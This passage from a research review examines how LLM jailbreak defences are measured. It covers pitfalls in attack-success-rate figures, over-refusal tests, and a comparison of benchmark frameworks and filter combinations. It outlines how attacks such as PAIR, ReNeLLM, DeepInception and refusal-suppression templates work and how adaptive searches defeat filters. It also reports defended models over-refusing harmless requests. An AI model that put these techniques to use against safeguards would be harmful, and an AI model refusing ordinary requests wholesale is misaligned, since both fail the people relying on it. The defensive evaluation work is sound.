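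Some requests in these sets are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten that Chu and colleagues had listed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high ASR on such requests may only mean that the model answers reasonable questions. Comparing ASRs between categories, such as politics and malware, is also unreliable because one category may contain milder requests.

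### Points and percentages

Papers often describe a defence by how much it reduces an ASR, which they can calculate in percentage points or relative to the starting value. With saved PAIR prompts, SmoothLLM lowered the ASR on Vicuna from 69% to 55% and on GPT-4 from 34% to 19%. These reductions are almost equal in percentage points (14 and 15), but the relative reductions are 20% and 44%, which make SmoothLLM seem more than twice as effective on GPT-4.

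The relative reduction is a useful measure of the share of an attack's successes that a defence removed, but it misleads readers who use it to compare systems with different baselines. Suppose one defence lowers the ASR on its model from 80% to 8%, and another lowers it from 10% to 2% on a different model. The reductions are 90% and 80%, but the attack still succeeds four times as often against the system with the larger reduction.

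Percentage changes are unstable when the baseline is small. If an attack has one success at baseline, one success more or fewer is a 100% change. When a paper averages percentage reductions over several attacks, one changed outcome for a weak attack can count as much as 90 for a strong one. Luo and Han average reductions in this way, but they ran their main comparison on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because the attacks had high ASRs on those models. This choice makes the percentages more stable but relies on older models.

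False positives by the judge also make relative reductions look smaller, especially when the baseline is low. With the error rates of JailbreakBench's judge, a true fall from 50% to 2% would appear as a fall from 53% to 13%, so a 96% reduction would look like a 75% reduction. A true fall from 10% to 2% would appear as a fall from 20% to 13%, so an 80% reduction would look like one of about 33%.

### Refusing everything

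A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Each ASR therefore needs to appear next to a measure of how the same system, with the same settings, handles harmless requests.

A defence that refuses a random share r of all prompts multiplies the ASR for one attempt by (1 − r). If r is 50%, an ASR of 60% falls to 30%, but the system also refuses half of all harmless requests. A defence has to do better than random refusal to show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

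JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with one about businesses that have misused donations. Without any added defence, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama-2 more than 60%. Some of Llama-2's resistance to jailbreaks may therefore come from refusing anything on a sensitive topic. Chao and colleagues flag submitted models and defences that refuse more than 90% of the harmless requests, which catches only extreme cases. They describe the test as a quick check, not a full measure of usefulness.

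Another common test is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. Beyer and colleagues note that many papers on defences measure general ability but omit such tests, although each prompt needs only one answer and no attack search.

Luo and Han report both kinds of measure, and their results for GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, show why one is not enough. Answer quality here is a judge model's score for answers to ordinary instructions.

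| Defence added to GPT-5.4-mini | Average reduction in ASR | XSTest prompts rejected | Change in answer quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters | 100% | 7.6% | +1.4% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 92% | 8.0% | −1.9% |
| Two input filters | 90% | 1.2% | −6.3% |

The system with the most filters rejected 19 of the 250 XSTest prompts but had the best answer quality, possibly because the safety reminder led to clearer answers. The system with only two input filters rejected just three XSTest prompts and lost the most quality. An input filter can block a prompt but can't change the answer to one it lets through. So apart from scoring noise, the loss must come from the filters blocking ordinary instructions, a problem that XSTest did not reveal.

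## How do current benchmarks treat defended models?

Luo and Han obtained those results with CASCADE, a procedure for testing defences and combining them. Several other frameworks also run many attacks from one code base, but they differ in how they handle defended targets. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against 16 defences, and *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 against 29. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models without adding any defence.

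| Framework | Defended targets | Prompts used on them | What the attacker sees | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | Hardened checkpoints | New search on each model, with transferred GCG in its own column | Weights of open models, text from closed ones | Set separately for each attack |
| JailbreakBench | Defences at inference | Saved prompts from the undefended model | Nothing of the defence | Reported for the original search, not equal |
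| AISafetyLab | 13 defences at inference, 3 hardened checkpoints | Not stated | From text only to gradients, depending on the attack | Not stated |
| TeleAI-Safety | 24 defences at inference, 5 hardened checkpoints | Not stated with the results | From text only to gradients, depending on the attack | Not stated with the results |
| Jailbreak Foundry | None | None | Text, or partial access to the model | Taken from each attack's own paper |
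| CASCADE | Defences at inference | Ready-made prompts for four attacks, new ones for the fifth | Text only | Same with and without a defence |

Another framework, *PandaGuard* by Shen and colleagues (2025), implements 19 attacks and 12 defences. According to Chen and colleagues, it covers 49 models. Luo and Han report that it tested nine of the defences and that none was best in every case.

Papers that introduce a framework usually compare it with others by counting what each includes. Chen and colleagues compare six frameworks by whether each includes attacks, defences, judges and a standard dataset. Their comparison leaves out whether the attacks run against the defended model and how many tries each attack gets. A framework that replays old prompts through dozens of defences would therefore look more complete than one that attacks a few defences directly.

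### Rebuilt attacks without defences

Fang and colleagues use three language model agents to turn a jailbreak paper into working code. One agent plans the implementation, one writes it, and one checks the code against the plan. The whole process takes 28 minutes on average. The agents had official code for 22 of the 30 attacks and only the paper for the other eight.

The success rates of the rebuilt attacks are on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual errors range from 16 points too low to 20 points too high and are typically nearly 6 points. Such errors can reverse a ranking. On GPT-4, an attack called SCP has a published rate of 92% and another called JailExpert has 76%, but the rebuilt SCP reached 80% and the rebuilt JailExpert reached 90%.

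The average is also close to zero partly because another agent looked for mistakes when a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published result, but not when an attack did much better than published. These checks cut the average shortfall for the six attacks concerned from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which moves the average over all 30 by about 1.7 points.

Access to the original code made a larger difference. In a test on five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% for versions built from the paper alone and 86.3% for versions built with the official code. That gap is larger than the 14 points by which SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna in JailbreakBench. A paper that takes its undefended figure from one implementation and its defended figure from another could easily report a difference between the implementations as an effect of the defence.

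Fang and colleagues plan to add defences later. Their software already has an interface for changing the prompt and processing the response, which suits paraphrasers and filters. SmoothLLM would be harder to fit in because it has to call the model ten times between those two steps.

Rerunning the attacks against a defended model will matter more for some attacks than for others. By the paper's classification, 16 of the 30 attacks write a single prompt, and only six, including PAIR and TAP, use the target's answers to improve the next prompt. A defence can change which prompts those six try next. For most of the others, it can only change whether a prompt works and, if the attack makes several tries, when the attack stops.

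### Different results on the same model

Zhang and colleagues list hardened checkpoints and inference-time defences in one table. They ran everything on Vicuna-7B, with 50 HarmBench requests and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They do not say whether they reran each attack's search on each defended model.

The software makes it easy to treat the two kinds of defence differently. An attack reads the name of its target from a configuration file, so an experimenter can run it against a hardened checkpoint. In the paper's example of an inference-time defence, the defended model instead receives one finished attack prompt.

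The results suggest that the inference-time defences were tested on saved prompts rather than new ones. The perplexity filter leaves the success rates of two attacks unchanged: PAIR stays at 64%, and AdvPrompter, which trains a model to write attack suffixes, stays at 32%. A new search that makes random choices would produce the same number of successes on 50 requests only about one time in ten. With SmoothLLM, PAIR's rate rises from 64% to 82%, and Jailbroken's rises from 46% to 62%. Jailbroken uses fixed prompt formats, so PAIR's rise need not come from a new search.

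If new attack searches were run against the hardened checkpoints, the table mixes results from two different tests. In that case, it can't show whether Safe Unlearning, a trained defence with an average attack success rate of 15%, is weaker than Goal Prioritization, an added instruction with an average of 10%.

The table shows that a defence can do badly on both safety and usefulness. In this implementation, erase-and-check refused 99.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, yet AutoDAN succeeded on 66% of harmful requests. This may be because deleting a few words can make a short harmless prompt look suspicious without exposing the harmful part of a long AutoDAN prompt.

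Chen and colleagues also test their defences on Vicuna-7B, with 342 requests. In their formula for ASR, the attack prompt A(h) depends only on the harmful request h, so it could come from a saved set or from a new search on the defended target. Their defence tables have no undefended column. The undefended rates for Vicuna are in another table and match the average verdict of 19 judges. These judges disagree widely, with rates for PAIR ranging from 2% to 98%. For AutoDAN, however, all 19 rates fall between 49% and 51%, including that of a judge that gives most other attacks less than 5%, which suggests an error in the data.

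The two frameworks can therefore give quite different results for the same attack, defence and model:

| Attack and defence on Vicuna-7B | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepInception, no defence | 70% | 68% |
| DeepInception, Prompt Guard | 0% | 37% |
| DeepInception, perplexity filter | 70% | 37% |
| PAIR, no defence | 64% | 74% |
| PAIR, Prompt Guard | 0% | 1% |
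| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 82% | 37% |

DeepInception is a template that wraps the request in layers of fiction, so a new search can't explain its results. The choice of judge can't easily explain the Prompt Guard row either. Prompt Guard is an input filter, and if it had blocked every DeepInception prompt in both tests, neither judge would have found a harmful answer. The filter's settings probably differed between the tests, but so did the requests.

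The two papers disagree even on whether SmoothLLM helps against PAIR. Differences in the judge, the number of tries, the defence's settings or the origin of the prompts could explain this. Zhang and colleagues warn that their comparisons may be unfair, since many of the responses counted as successes for DeepInception were stories or repetitions of the question.

### CASCADE's equal budgets

Luo and Han state their budgets and the source of every attack prompt, so it is possible to work out what their results mean. Their procedure has four steps:

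1. Run 19 attacks on six undefended models and keep five effective ones of different kinds.
2. Measure how 15 defences and their combinations affect ordinary answers, and drop those that lower quality most.
3. Run the five attacks against the remaining defences, with the same maximum number of target calls as in step 1.
4. Combine the best defences from different stages and test quality and ASR again.

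CASCADE's stages are input filters, changes to the prompt, and output filters. It leaves out hardened checkpoints because it is meant for people who can't retrain the model. SmoothLLM was among the 15 defences but was dropped in step 2, so it was not tested against the five attacks.

Four of the five attacks use ready-made prompts. Prompt with RS, which the paper calls Adaptive, uses a published template and suffix. DSN uses five suffixes, two optimised on Vicuna-7B and three on Llama-2-7B. Refusal Suppression is a single template that tells the model not to refuse, and SequentialBreak uses three templates that place the request within a longer task.

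Only ReNeLLM writes new prompts during the test, with Vicuna-13B as its attacker model. The defence may still have little influence on their wording. Fang and colleagues classify ReNeLLM as a sampling attack, which generates variants independently and doesn't learn from the target's answers. TAP does learn from the target's answers, but it was less successful than ReNeLLM on undefended models and did not get past step 1. CASCADE does not include PAIR.

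Luo and Han recommend three combinations. The smallest uses two input filters, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard. The other two replace WildGuard with GPT-OSS-Safeguard and add output filters, and the largest also adds a safety reminder to the prompt. These are the results on Vicuna:

| Attack | Calls allowed | Different prompts per request | No defence | Two input filters | Two input and two output filters | Two input filters, reminder and three output filters |
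| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt with RS | 15 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Refusal Suppression | 5 | 1 | 94% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| SequentialBreak | 36 | 3 | 100% | 9% | 20% | 5% |
| DSN | 15 | 5 | 93% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| ReNeLLM | 80 | up to 80 | 91% | 43% | 4% | 5% |

Across Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the three combinations reduce the ASR by an average of 87%, 95% and 97%. They lower answer quality by about 10%, 8% and 9%, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The largest combination adds about two seconds per answer, and the middle one adds half a second. Without filters, changes to the prompt reduce the ASR by an average of 31% at best.

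The two input filters average 87%, but the figures for ReNeLLM are 43% on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5. Part of the reason is that attacks given the same number of calls don't all have the same chance against an input filter. A classifier such as Prompt Guard gives the same prompt the same verdict every time, so sending one template 15 times gives the model 15 chances to comply if the filter lets the template through, but none if the filter blocks it. ReNeLLM can try up to 80 different prompts, and only one has to get past the filters and work on the model.

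Adding two output filters to Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard cut ReNeLLM's success rate on Vicuna from 48% to 4%. SequentialBreak's success rate barely changed, going from 19% to 20%. Combining filters therefore helps, but how much depends on whether the filters miss the same attacks.

Some small differences between the combinations are unreliable. Prompt with RS succeeded 0% of the time against two input filters, Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, but 3% of the time after Luo and Han added output filters. The extra filters can't have caused this rise. Three points are small next to a fall from 100%, but they are a reason not to read much into the difference between average reductions of 95% and 97%.

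The tests on newer models have a different weakness, because some attacks rarely succeed on these models even without a defence. On GPT-5.4-mini, DSN succeeded on only 4 of 200 requests before Luo and Han added any defence. With two input and two output filters, it still succeeded on one request, which lowers the average reduction by 5 points. With the two input filters alone, ReNeLLM succeeded on 43 requests, which lowers the average by about 8 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a better test because most of the attacks worked on it without a defence. There, two input filters reduced ReNeLLM's success rate only from 92% to 57%, while the middle combination reduced it to 6%.

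CASCADE gives good evidence for combining input and output filters against attackers who copy published prompts or generate variations of them. It gives much less support for relying on two input filters when memory is limited, because ReNeLLM often gets past them.

None of the results shows how well the combinations would resist an attack search that adapts to them. In the perplexity experiments by Boreiko and colleagues, the success rate of Prompt with RS rose from 0% to 82% when the search accounted for the filter, so CASCADE's 0% results for the same attack may not hold against an adaptive search either. A company that follows the recommendations could check this by running PAIR or TAP against its chosen combination. PAIR's default call limit is only slightly higher than the 80 calls ReNeLLM already receives.

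### Hosted models with unknown defences

When Luo and Han add a filter to GPT-5.4-mini, the "undefended" model is OpenAI's service without that filter. The service may already include other filters. If the new filter blocks the same prompts as an existing one, it will appear to have no effect, although it might protect a model without any filters well.

An outsider usually can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a separate filter. Hu and colleagues, who developed the Jailbreak-Zero attack, report that GPT-5 returned an error for most of their inputs, which they attributed to a defence outside the model. That interpretation is reasonable, but an error message alone doesn't show what triggered it.

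Other researchers did get harmful answers from GPT-5. Chen and colleagues report an average ASR of 28% over 15 attacks, and He and colleagues reached 50% with TAP. GPT-5's response may therefore depend on the date, the account or the kind of prompt.

How errors are counted can also change the result considerably. Suppose 100 attack prompts produce 70 errors, 18 refusals and 12 harmful answers. The ASR is 12% if errors count as failures and 40% if the experimenter leaves them out. If the errors were deliberate blocks, 12% is the right figure for the service. If they came from an outage, the experimenter should send the prompts again. In either case, the 40% does not measure the model's own resistance, because prompts that pass a filter may be easier or harder for the model to refuse than those the filter blocks.

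A simple formula shows why testing the service can't separate the two defences. Let b be the share of attack prompts that an outside filter blocks, and m the share of the remaining prompts that get a harmful answer. With one prompt per request, the success rate is

ASR = (1 − b) · m.

An ASR of 10% could come from a filter that blocks 80% of prompts and a model that complies with half of the rest, or from a model with no filter that complies with 10% of prompts. The difference matters if an attacker finds a way around the filter, or if the provider offers the same model elsewhere without it.

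Chen and colleagues found an average ASR of about 32% for nine hosted models and 42% for five open ones. Over the 15 attacks they ran on both groups, the open models' average is 40%. After examining samples, they attribute the gap to content moderation around the hosted models. Some prompts may well have triggered moderation, but several of the hosted models are also much larger and newer than Vicuna, so better training could explain part of the gap.

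The explanations in *Jailbreak Foundry* have the same problem. Attacks that put the request into code, database queries or equations succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial assistants to be helpful with structured requests, which makes these attacks more likely to succeed. A filter that works well on ordinary prose but badly on code could also make GPT-5.1 look especially vulnerable to this kind of attack. Outsiders can't examine GPT-5.1 on its own, as they can with GPT-OSS-120B.

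Experimenters can still compare complete services. If they send the same attacks to two services in the same week, with ordinary accounts and equal numbers of calls, they can learn which one gave that attacker harmful answers more often. They can also repeat the test later to see whether a service has changed, but they can't tell whether the provider changed the weights, the filter or the system prompt. The result describes the whole service on that date, so a table should not list it as the robustness of the model's weights.

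If a service labels blocked prompts, the experimenter can report blocks and refusals separately, but still can't tell what the model would have done with the blocked prompts. Luo and Han ran into this limit with the strongest commercial models, on which their attacks almost never succeeded in pilot runs. They suggest that future studies use providers' own red-teaming programmes, some of which might let researchers control the internal safety settings. An experimenter could then run the same attack with and without the outside filters, and measure how much the model and the filters each contribute to the defence.
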